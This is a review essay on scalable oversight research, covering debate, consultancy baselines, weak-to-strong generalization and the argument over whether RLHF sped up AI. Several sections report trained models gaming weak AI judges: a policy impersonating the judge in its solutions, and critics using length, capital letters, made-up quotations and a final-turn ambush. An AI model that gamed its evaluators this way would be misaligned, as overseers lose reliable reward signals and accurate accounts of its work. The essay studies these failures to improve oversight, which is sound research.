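*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simplified sandwiching experiment run at Anthropic. The researchers chose two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU draws on practice exams for students and professionals, and QuALITY has questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to consult. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant trained with RLHF. The questions came with answer keys, so the researchers didn't need experts to score the answers.

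| Percentage of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Assistant alone, answering directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Assistant alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participant with assistant | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Bowman and colleagues called chatting with the model a trivial baseline strategy. People using an ordinary assistant this way scored 75.4% on MMLU questions, so a debate experiment on the same questions would have to beat that score. A scheme that scored 70% would fall short of this baseline but would look like a success if it were compared only with a person working alone.

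The experiment was small and in some ways too easy. Each average covers four people, because the researchers removed one participant from each task who did better alone than the assistant did. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn which strategies worked. Nobody supervising a very capable system would have that help. Even when participants' combined vote on an MMLU question had the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

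Other researchers have kept the answer keys and replaced the participants with weaker language models, which is much cheaper. Neither the judge nor the model being judged sees the key, which the researchers use only for scoring. Kenton and colleagues did this on nine tasks, with about 5 million model calls. Elasky and colleagues used programming problems, where the judge had to decide whether a program was correct without seeing its results on the hidden tests.

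The weakness of this approach is that developers least need a new scheme for tasks with an answer key, since they could train on the key. Success on these tasks may not carry over to tasks without one. Bowman and colleagues pointed out that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so their assistant had in a sense already trained on the task.

### The gap between baseline and ceiling

A score of 75% is hard to interpret without knowing what the ordinary method achieves and what would be possible with correct labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a measure for this at OpenAI. They used a small model as a stand-in for a human supervisor and a large model as a stand-in for a system that surpasses people. They measured three things:

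1. Weak performance is the small model's score after training on correct labels.
2. Weak-to-strong performance is the large model's score after training on labels that the small model produced.
3. Strong ceiling performance is the large model's score after training on correct labels.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

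Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 90%. If the large model gets 69% after ordinary training on the small model's labels, it has recovered 9 of the 30 points, so the PGR is 0.3. If a new training method gets it to 75%, the PGR is 0.5. The new method adds only 0.2, because ordinary training had already recovered the rest. Since PGR is zero at the small model's score, a method can have a PGR well above zero without beating the baseline of ordinary training.

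Burns and colleagues tested the GPT-4 family of models on standard language tasks, chess puzzles and the human comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. In the last test, people's choices counted as the correct labels, so the ceiling was a reward model trained on them in the ordinary way. The small model stood in for a person judging something beyond their ability. The large model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap between the small model and the ceiling, and almost never more than 20%.

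The large model was learning to copy its supervisor's mistakes. When the supervisor was much smaller, accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. Stopping training at the peak added about 5 points to the performance gap recovered (PGR), but Burns and colleagues called this "cheating" because they needed the correct labels to find the peak. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later gave theoretical reasons for not training a strong model too long on weak labels.

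They also tried training the large model to predict the text of the conversations first, without showing it which answers people preferred. This also improved the model trained on correct labels, so they raised the ceiling to match. Otherwise, the results would have attributed to the new method an improvement available to any method. Combining the extra training with the ideal stopping point brought the PGR to between 30% and 40%.

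Burns and colleagues concluded that simple RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. Their result is reasonable evidence that a reward model won't easily overcome a weak supervisor's errors, although they never trained a policy against one. Their setup may also be too optimistic, because models trained on human writing may find it easier to imitate people's mistakes than a small model's. They also checked their methods against the correct labels many times during development, though they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks for later. Researchers still use the measure, for example in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025).

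### What stands in for human feedback in debate research

Most debate experiments don't train anything. They measure how often a judge picks the right answer after a debate, so they need a version of human feedback that gives a judge's accuracy too. Researchers have used several:

| Stand-in | What the judge gets |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | The question and the possible answers |
| Answer only | The question and a stronger model's answer |
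| Assigned consultancy | Arguments from a stronger model for an answer picked at random |
| Open consultancy | Arguments from a stronger model for the answer it chose |

A judge working alone gets nothing from the stronger model, so this baseline is a useful floor but a poor imitation of RLHF. The floor is especially low when the judge lacks information that the debaters have. In Khan and colleagues' reading test, model judges who couldn't see the story were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. The ceiling was 92.5%, the accuracy of the best model judge when it could read the story.

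In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argues for an answer, and the judge can usually ask it questions. Researchers have mostly assigned the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. Kenton and colleagues meant this to simulate a worst case of RLHF, in which people can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The setup remains common, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used it as their baseline in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They also asked judges for their opinions beforehand. The people who went on to see consultancies were already right 51% of the time, compared with 41% for those who went on to see debates, so comparing only final scores would have hidden this initial difference.

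Roger (2024) argued in *Open consultancy* that assigning the consultant a side makes the baseline too weak. As a hypothetical example, if a judge accepts the consultant's answer to some question 80% of the time when it is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong, the judge will be correct 80% of the time when the consultant is assigned the right answer and 30% of the time when it is assigned the wrong one, an average of 55%.

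In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which side to argue, is trained to win the judge's approval, and has its choice taken as the final answer. Arguing for the right answer wins approval slightly more often, so a consultant that can identify the right answer will learn to choose it every time. Open consultancy therefore gets 100%, with the same judge and the same arguments as when the side is assigned. An experiment that counts only the judge's individual verdicts misses this effect of training. If debate scored 75% on such questions, it would look far better than consultancy with assigned sides and far worse than open consultancy.

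RLHF is closer to open consultancy, since the policy chooses what to say and gets a reward when people like it. Roger noted that the resemblance isn't exact, because reward models score responses on more than how convincing they are and may have learned some of the right answers in training.

Kenton and colleagues' main result shows that the choice of baseline can change a study's conclusion. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task, but it had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone when the judge had the same information as the debaters. They acknowledged that assigned consultancy was probably a weak baseline.

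Researchers who work on debate have defended the random assignment. One replied to Roger that if a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by agreeing with everything it says, without supervising it at all. Random assignment starts the judge at 50%, which makes it easier to measure how much the judge learns from each method. He also thought the fair comparison for open consultancy was a debate in which the model also chooses its answer, and Roger accepted that this kind of debate would share the benefits of training.

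Another researcher objected that consultancy doesn't guarantee the truth an advantage. A model can argue plausibly that the square root of 3 is rational, and a judge who hears no opposing argument may believe it. If the wrong answer is more convincing, a model trained with open consultancy will learn to pick it every time. Assigned consultancy does better in this case, but is still right slightly less than half the time.

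*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates the problem of agreeing with the model through an imaginary method called OpenTrust, in which the judge always believes the AI. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to argue for on school maths problems, it chose the correct one over 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore beat most oversight methods today, but it would fail completely with a deceptive model. Elasky and colleagues partly avoid this problem by scoring the judge separately on right and wrong answers and averaging the two scores, so a judge who approves everything does badly.

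Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed measuring how much better honesty pays than lying:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\top} - \log p_{\bot}$$

ASD stands for agent score difference. Here $p_{\top}$ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after hearing a model argue for it, and $p_{\bot}$ is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after hearing a model argue for that one. With the 80% and 70% from the earlier example, the ASD is about 0.13, so honesty has a slight advantage. The measure doesn't depend on which side today's models would choose, but it assumes that a model told to argue for a false answer behaves like a deceptive one. In a small test with 100 maths questions and a single judge model, the simplest stand-in for RLHF had the judge hear one argument for one answer. This gave honesty no more of an advantage than letting the judge decide without any arguments,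 and consultancy did worse than both.

Neither kind of consultancy experiment has settled what training would do. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues found that judges in open consultancy were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or wrong answer. But Roger, discussing the paper, pointed out that they had not tested whether a consultant trained to be convincing would still argue for what it believed. Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment came closer, since their model chose which answer to argue for. It became more persuasive but hardly more accurate, which counts against Roger's optimism, although reported bugs in the study weaken this evidence. A direct test of debate would train one policy with debate and another with human feedback at the same cost, then score both against answers that neither had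 seen.

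## Whether debate has beaten its baselines

Early tests of debate on written questions found little benefit. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue over questions about the QuALITY short stories, and reading the arguments did not make judges significantly more accurate. A year later Julian Michael and colleagues found that debates between skilled people helped judges, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. AI debaters did better in 2024, when Khan and colleagues let them read a story that the judge couldn't see. Both people and models judged more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer. But Kenton, Siegel and colleagues got mixed results that year on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. Some of the earlier benefit probably came from debaters telling the judge what was in the story, rather than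 helping the judge check an answer.

In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael called consultancy "the stand in for RLHF". Most debate experiments compare debate with consultancy or with a model judge working alone, so what a win for debate means depends on which baseline the study used.

### A critic who helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's work when the judge can see everything. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution, and a second copy, the critic, decided whether to agree with it. The two then argued, and the weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which involve working out a rule from a few coloured grids and applying it to a new one.

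The main baseline was open consultancy, in which the same proposer argued for the same solution as in debate, but without a critic. Elasky and colleagues also tested a judge that saw only the problem and the solution, which they considered the closest match to an ordinary model judge in AI feedback.

They scored the judges by macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall. For right answers, precision $P$ is the share of the judge's approvals that were deserved, and recall $R$ is the share of right answers that the judge approved. F1 for wrong answers works the same way with rejections, and macro-F1 is the average of the two:

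$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} \qquad\qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{F_1^{\text{right}} + F_1^{\text{wrong}}}{2}$$

If 60.8% of the solutions are right, a judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 60.8%, which sounds better than guessing. But its F1 is 0.76 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.38.

The original paper covered five pairings of models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added three more on hard mathematics problems. The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

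| Task | Debaters | Judge | Judge sees only the solution | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Code | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
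| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| Maths | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

Debate beat open consultancy by 14 to 16 points on three of the original five pairings and made no significant difference on the other two. One of the three gains, for the larger Qwen models on code, shrank to 7 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. With the maths results included, debate beat open consultancy on five of the eight pairings.

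Debate compares less favourably with a judge that sees only the solution. It was clearly ahead on four pairings, about level on three, and 5 points behind on the weakest maths pairing. For GPT-OSS on maths, debate beat consultancy by 6 points but was no better than the judge alone, because the consultant's extra arguments had made the judge worse by persuading it to approve wrong answers. Developers using AI feedback wouldn't normally let the model argue for its answer at length, so the judge alone is the better baseline for them.

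Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped under two conditions. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. Models were better at checking solutions than at writing them in every pairing, so that alone wasn't enough. For GPT-OSS on code, the critic was slightly worse than the judge at spotting wrong answers, so it had nothing useful to add. That judge also checked less when a critic was involved. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, it had worked through the problem itself in 82% after a consultancy but only 31% after a debate. In the three successful pairings, the judges did so in 91% to 100% of debates.

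Working through the problem didn't make the judges independent of the critic, though. For the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The researchers concluded that much of the benefit probably came from the judge accepting a better critic's verdict. This is useful if the critic is honest, but such a judge provides little protection against a dishonest critic.

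The critic mostly helped the judge reject wrong solutions. In the original paper's three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right solutions that it rejected hardly changed. This is the more useful improvement for training, because approving a wrong solution teaches the policy to produce more like it, while rejecting a right one only wastes a good example.

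Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later rounds of argument, the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time in the successful pairings. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also found that the number of turns made no significant difference in their small test on school maths. In that test, debate gave honest answers a bigger advantage than consultancy, a single one-sided argument, or a judge working alone. In Elasky and colleagues' code experiments, the gap remained even when the baseline used more computing power by adding a second consultant, which argued for the same side and so gave the judge no reason to doubt the answer.

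Another debate researcher worried that macro-F1 favours debate, because it rewards judges that divide their verdicts more evenly between approval and rejection, and consultancy makes judges approve more. Elasky and colleagues replied with two checks. On the larger Qwen models' code, they calculated that random judges with the same approval rates as the real judges would produce a difference of only about 1 point, compared with the 14 they had measured. Plain accuracy also improved, by 8 to 11 points in the original three pairings and by 2.5 and 5 points in the two successful maths pairings.

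The same researcher said that a critic who is free to agree with the proposer isn't really an adversary, and that the setup was closer to "a scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues agreed that their version wasn't adversarial. Their results are therefore good evidence that a second opinion from a capable model improves a weak judge's verdicts, but weaker evidence for the game that Irving and colleagues designed. The judge and critic also always came from the same family of models and may have shared blind spots.

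### People as judges

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments on people, with 507 participants in total and about 100 in each. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each participant chose which of two statements they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

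In the experiment with a single judge and a single debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In the consultancy experiment, where the participant could question one model arguing for an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

These results favour debate, but less strongly than the two changes suggest. The people who saw debates had started further behind. Guessing would have given 50%, so if the arguments unsettled some participants and they switched answers at random, their scores would have drifted up towards 50%, which could explain up to 8.7 points of the 16.3-point gain. The final scores differed by 8.8 points, but with about 100 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points. Carro and colleagues tested whether each group improved, but a significant gain in one group and none in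 the other doesn't prove that the two groups differ.

Some of their other results suggest that people did learn something. Across their pooled debate experiments, 61% of all judgments were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of judgments were that confident, but a developer could use those as labels and discard the rest. Combining people's verdicts also helped. When the researchers grouped participants and gave confident votes more weight, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss a debate afterwards did not help.

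Model judges gained much less. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time before a debate and 78.9% afterwards. Consultancy lowered its score by a similar amount, from 84.4% to 76.6%. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, made no significant difference to three other commercial models, and reduced the small open model Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues think the models already knew most of the facts from their training, so they had little to gain from a debate, and the debater on the wrong side could talk them out of a correct answer. When the researchers told the models to hold a belief about each topic, which was false in half the cases, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 10 points and GPT-4o's by 7, but did little for the others.

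The comparison also shares the weakness Roger identified in assigned consultancy, so a person rating ordinary chatbot answers to these questions might have done better than 48.8%. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

### Training on the verdicts

Better verdicts might not produce a better model, because the model can learn to exploit the judge's remaining mistakes. A more direct test is to compare a model trained with debate to one trained without it. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on the QuALITY stories with a variant of direct preference optimization, using a model judge that couldn't see the text. The judge became more accurate. But the debaters had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate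 training made a model's own answers better.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran that test at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The policy was a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not yet reinforcement learning. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept fixed. The tasks were competition-style maths problems with known answers, which the researchers hid from the judge and used only for measurement. Working alone, the judge solved about 66% of the problems. The policy started slightly below the judge and soon overtook it.

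The baseline was ordinary AI feedback. The policy wrote a solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favour, so 6 votes out of 8 earned 0.75. In debate training, the policy wrote the solution as Alice, then criticised it as Bob before the judge voted. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour and Bob's was the rest, or 0.25 in this example. A third policy, trained with the correct answers as its reward, served as a ceiling.

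On problems that the models had not trained on, peak accuracy was 72.6% for AI feedback, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for the ceiling. The gap recovered was

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} = \frac{2.1}{4.7} \approx 0.45$$

This calculation sets zero at the baseline's score, whereas Burns and colleagues set it at the weak supervisor's score. Any result above zero here means that debate did better than the baseline.

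The 45% is a rough figure, because it divides one small difference by another. Debate's peak was probably at least 73.7%, the lower end of the researchers' interval. At 73.7%, with the baseline and ceiling unchanged, debate would have recovered only 23% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% chance that debate had a higher peak than the baseline, but acknowledged that this was overconfident because they had treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They trained the baseline three times, debate four times with slightly different settings, and the ceiling only once.

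The bigger difference appeared after the peak. As training continued, the baseline's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Debate's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. This matters because developers would use debate on work with no answer key, such as summarising a long report, where they couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked. A developer who trained for too long with AI feedback alone could end up with a much worse model despite its higher reward, while debate would give roughly the same result at almost any stopping point after the plateau.

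The baseline's policy had learned to fool the judge. It added comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or an opponent, in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all of them by 60%. It also used authoritative language and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate training, Alice didn't learn to impersonate others, though she still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

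Slower learning might explain part of the delay in hacking. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value, and half of each training batch went to teaching Bob. Both changes would postpone hacking as well as progress. Running the baseline at the same lower rate would show how much of the difference the learning rate explains. Slower learning probably doesn't explain everything, because Alice and Bob both seemed to stop improving well before the end of training, and Alice's accuracy held steady.

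The researchers also tried to fix the baseline without adding a critic. In one attempt, the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred, much as people usually compare outputs in RLHF. The policy hacked this reward even faster, because the judge chose between solutions on grounds other than correctness. Making the policy write in short numbered steps also did worse than the plain baseline.

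They also weakened the judge further by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The baseline collapsed sooner. Debate with one critique lasted longer, and letting Alice reply to the critique raised accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved with a critique alone. With the normal judge, Alice's reply had added nothing, which fits Elasky and colleagues' finding about rebuttals. Extra rounds may be useful only when the judge is too weak to check the first critique.

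### Why tricks spread more easily than skill

Kenton and colleagues compared each policy's reward on its training problems with its reward on new ones. With the answer checker, the reward was much higher on the training problems, which suggests the policy was learning things that didn't carry over to new ones. The gap was much smaller with a model judge, with or without debate.

The likely explanation for this apparent advantage of model judges is worrying. A trick that fools the judge on one problem will probably fool it on the next, whereas a method for solving one kind of problem may not help with another. When the researchers cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the gap for the answer checker widened much more than the gap for the judge. They concluded that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning maths, though they didn't claim to fully understand the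 effect. If they are right, a fairly small number of tasks where the judge is easy to fool could teach a policy to fool it everywhere.

### When the critic fools the judge

Debate gives the critic a reason to mislead the judge too. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs without word limits, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton (2026), in a post with the same title as the paper, say that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers solved this by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Alice's solutions had no such limit, and Bob could still reason privately at any length. However, 150 words may not be enough for a critic to explain a subtle mistake.

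Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models results in hacking the judge by default, unless developers restrict the players. Instructions alone didn't help. One version of Bob's prompt told him that his duty was to the truth and that he should confirm correct solutions. He often did early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded and behaved the same way as a Bob whose prompt had told him to argue against Alice. Some of his objections identified real gaps in her reasoning, but others quibbled over the wording of the problem. With the weakened judge, he made up quotations and accused Alice of misreading the question.

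Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very troubled by Bob's dishonesty, because after training a developer would keep only Alice's solutions and discard the critiques. They compare Bob to a motivated lawyer making the strongest possible case. They think an unfair critic might even help, because Alice has to write solutions that survive the attack. But they admit that Bob fell short of this ideal when he used bold type and capital letters to demand a verdict.

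Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, found a similar problem. They trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B as both proposer and critic on school competition problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a version with more turns, it agreed with the proposer and then attacked in its final message, when the proposer could no longer answer. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

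Surprisingly, the proposer's accuracy kept rising anyway. As in Roger's consultancy example, training needs only a judge that approves right answers more often than wrong ones. If, hypothetically, the critic's tactics led the judge to approve 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, training would still favour right solutions even though most were rejected. The signal would disappear only if the critic could get right and wrong solutions rejected at the same rate.

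The proposer trained with debate performed between one trained by the judge alone and one trained on correct answers, as the researchers had expected. When they used a judge as strong as the debaters, all the methods gave similar results, because that judge could already identify correct answers almost perfectly. Wells and colleagues presented this only as an illustration. They ran each method once and put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline's. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the model could already solve most of these problems, so the experiment limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement.

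In both training studies, critics learned to manipulate weak judges, but it remains unclear whether developers need to train the critic at all. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) approximated training by generating many attempts and keeping those that the judge liked best. Optimising the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as optimising both sides. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, a fixed critic did no better than AI feedback alone. The methods and tasks differed, and best-of-N selection can only pick from behaviour that the model already shows, so it may miss tactics that a critic would develop over a long training run. If a fixed critic is enough, developers could avoid much of the judge hacking, but debate would be closer to AI feedback with a good reviewer than to a contest between equals.

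### What debate has been compared with

The table lists the baseline in each of the main studies.

| Study | Baseline | Judge | Did the experiment train a model on the verdicts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Assigned consultancy | People and models | No |
| Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024 | Assigned and open consultancy, judge alone | Models | No |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Open consultancy, judge seeing only the solution | Models | No |
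| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Assigned consultancy | People and models | No |
| Wells and colleagues, 2026 | Model judge alone | Model | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Model judge alone | Model | Yes |

None of these experiments trained one model with debate and another with RLHF using human raters, and none of them both trained a model and used human judges. The best evidence that debate produces a better model is therefore that it beat AI feedback on maths problems, where the known answers already give developers a better reward.

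Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI feedback to be the baseline that matters. They argue that waiting for people's judgments is impractical when a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, and that people should instead design the rules of the debate and audit the results.

Debate's win over AI feedback doesn't show how it compares with RLHF using human raters. Someone reading the baseline's solutions would probably have noticed that the model was impersonating the judge, so human feedback might have resisted hacking for longer than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did, leaving debate less to improve on. But debate might also work better with human judges, since Carro and colleagues found that people gained more from reading debates than most of the models did. A human judge might also be less impressed than a small model by a critic writing in capital letters, which would let developers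 relax the word limits that now keep debate training stable.

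## Whether making human feedback work did more harm than good

Cotra also thought it seemed good to move AI labs away from easy, automated rewards and towards asking people. As a defence of RLHF research, this needs three premises:

1. Without the research, AI companies would have relied on automated rewards for longer.
2. Adopting human feedback sooner made AI less dangerous.
3. The costs, mainly faster progress towards dangerous AI, were smaller than the benefit.

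Christiano answered critics in early 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, with a broader case for the research than Cotra's. He thought few people would care about a possible flaw in RLHF if nobody had built RLHF or seen the flaw. Building it also taught safety researchers how to turn ideas into working systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, often dismissed plans as too complicated to work, but Christiano thought engineers could build complicated things in small steps, and that only practice would show this.

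### Whether RLHF sped up AI

Critics argued that RLHF turned raw models into profitable products, which attracted money and competitors and left less time to make AI safe. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made this case in reply to Christiano. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of this to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

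Christiano found the figure unreasonable at first. He thought that crediting every important decision at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft on the same scale would give a total far larger than the actual variation in AI investment. Habryka defended his estimate with a rough calculation. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion, that the amount varied by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products took off. That put the variation due to products at $50–125 billion. For his estimate to hold, ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of that, which he thought plausible for the most successful AI product so far.

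Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment, and said he would probably accept an increase of 2–5%. He also pointed out a flaw in the argument about totals. When causes are independent, their variances add up, but their typical sizes do not:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2$$

If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred separate causes could each shift it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

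Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, very advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka thought the difference was 8 to 16 weeks. His reasons were that money invested because of ChatGPT was more likely to go to companies trying to build such AI, and that there was a small chance the race had made a huge difference. He also worried about the number of companies in the race, and thought Microsoft and Google would be less careful than the existing AI labs.

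Christiano's better-known estimate, that he shortened the time to powerful AI by perhaps a few days, covers only his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He guessed that this work had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent, and three-tenths of a percent of four years is about four days. Someone could accept this estimate and still think ChatGPT shortened the time to powerful AI by months.

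Both men acknowledged that these numbers are all guesses. They also disagreed about how much a lost week matters. Christiano argued that slowing AI in 2022 would have left companies underestimating their models, so they would have increased spending more suddenly later, when AI was closer to being dangerous. He thought most useful safety work would happen in that later period, because researchers could then study realistic failures. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that an early delay of one year would take away half to two-thirds of a year later, for a net gain of four to six months.

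In that interview, Christiano thought the publicity around ChatGPT had probably done net harm by speeding up AI, though much less than speeding up AI in general, because governments had started to prepare. He also conceded that alignment research makes AI more usable, including for authoritarian governments. Such research could do net harm by using up time if people are also using that time to write laws and build institutions, but hardly if alignment research were the only reason to want more time. Christiano still thought it came out ahead, because it would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped up AI by a year. He thought anyone who wanted to slow AI should start by limiting computing power or more capable models. He had earlier compared avoiding RLHF to opposing a better tax code so that the public would hate taxes more.

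### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because ordinary people could easily talk to it and had not noticed how good language models had become. Habryka thought that a model trained on example conversations would have been much harder to control, especially to stop from saying offensive things, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, later told Patel that one round of fine-tuning on human-written examples would probably not have been enough. Without reinforcement learning, developers would have had to repeatedly fine-tune the model on its own answers after people had edited them. He thought this could have come "pretty close" to ChatGPT, but would have been "non-trivial".

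His answer partly supports both sides. It suggests, as Christiano had argued, that ChatGPT did not depend on the reinforcement learning algorithm. But the alternative Schulman described still relies on people judging what the model writes, and he said it looks a bit more like reinforcement learning than ordinary fine-tuning does. RLHF was probably not decisive if the term means the algorithm, but it may have been if it means repeated human correction of a model's own outputs.

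Schulman also thought the chat format mattered. Labelers had found it confusing to judge whether a model had completed a piece of text helpfully, but they knew intuitively how a helpful robot should behave. OpenAI had released an instruction-following model shortly before ChatGPT, and he thought putting a chat interface on it would have come "decently close", though it was worse at getting facts right and recognizing its limits. That model had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison shows the value of the chat format but can't show that RLHF was unnecessary. A chat format also wasn't enough by itself. Google had already built two chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, which Schulman described as good at conversation but used more for fun, such as playing a character, than for practical help.

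Patel said that by 2024 the Elo rating of OpenAI's GPT-4 had risen by about 100 points since its release. Elo ratings are based on comparisons between models, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of them. Schulman attributed most of the gain to post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. He credited more and better data, new kinds of annotation, and repeated rounds of release and data collection, so RLHF doesn't account for all of it. Christiano had expected RLHF to become more important over time, but he also thought that the more important it became, the more certain it would be that someone would build it.

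### Whether someone else would have built it

Christiano was sure that companies would have adopted RLHF eventually, unless a cruder method worked just as well. He thought Schulman's team would have built something equally good without the earlier safety work, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3. Schulman confirmed to Patel that GPT-3 had changed his direction.

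Habryka did not count Schulman as independent evidence, since he thought safety concerns had also influenced Schulman's choice of work. No other company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system by the time of ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. A similar project at a company with no connection to Christiano would have been more convincing.

Christiano also thought that the public would have noticed how capable language models were sooner or later, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. Schulman's account gives this some support. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI then used its existing process to train it to follow instructions. The results excited the company, though the model was unreliable and sometimes gave "pretty unhinged" answers. OpenAI therefore had a more impressive model on the way, but it was using RLHF on that model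 too. The evidence supports Christiano's view of when the public would have reacted better than it supports the idea that a company with no RLHF research behind it would have caused the same reaction.

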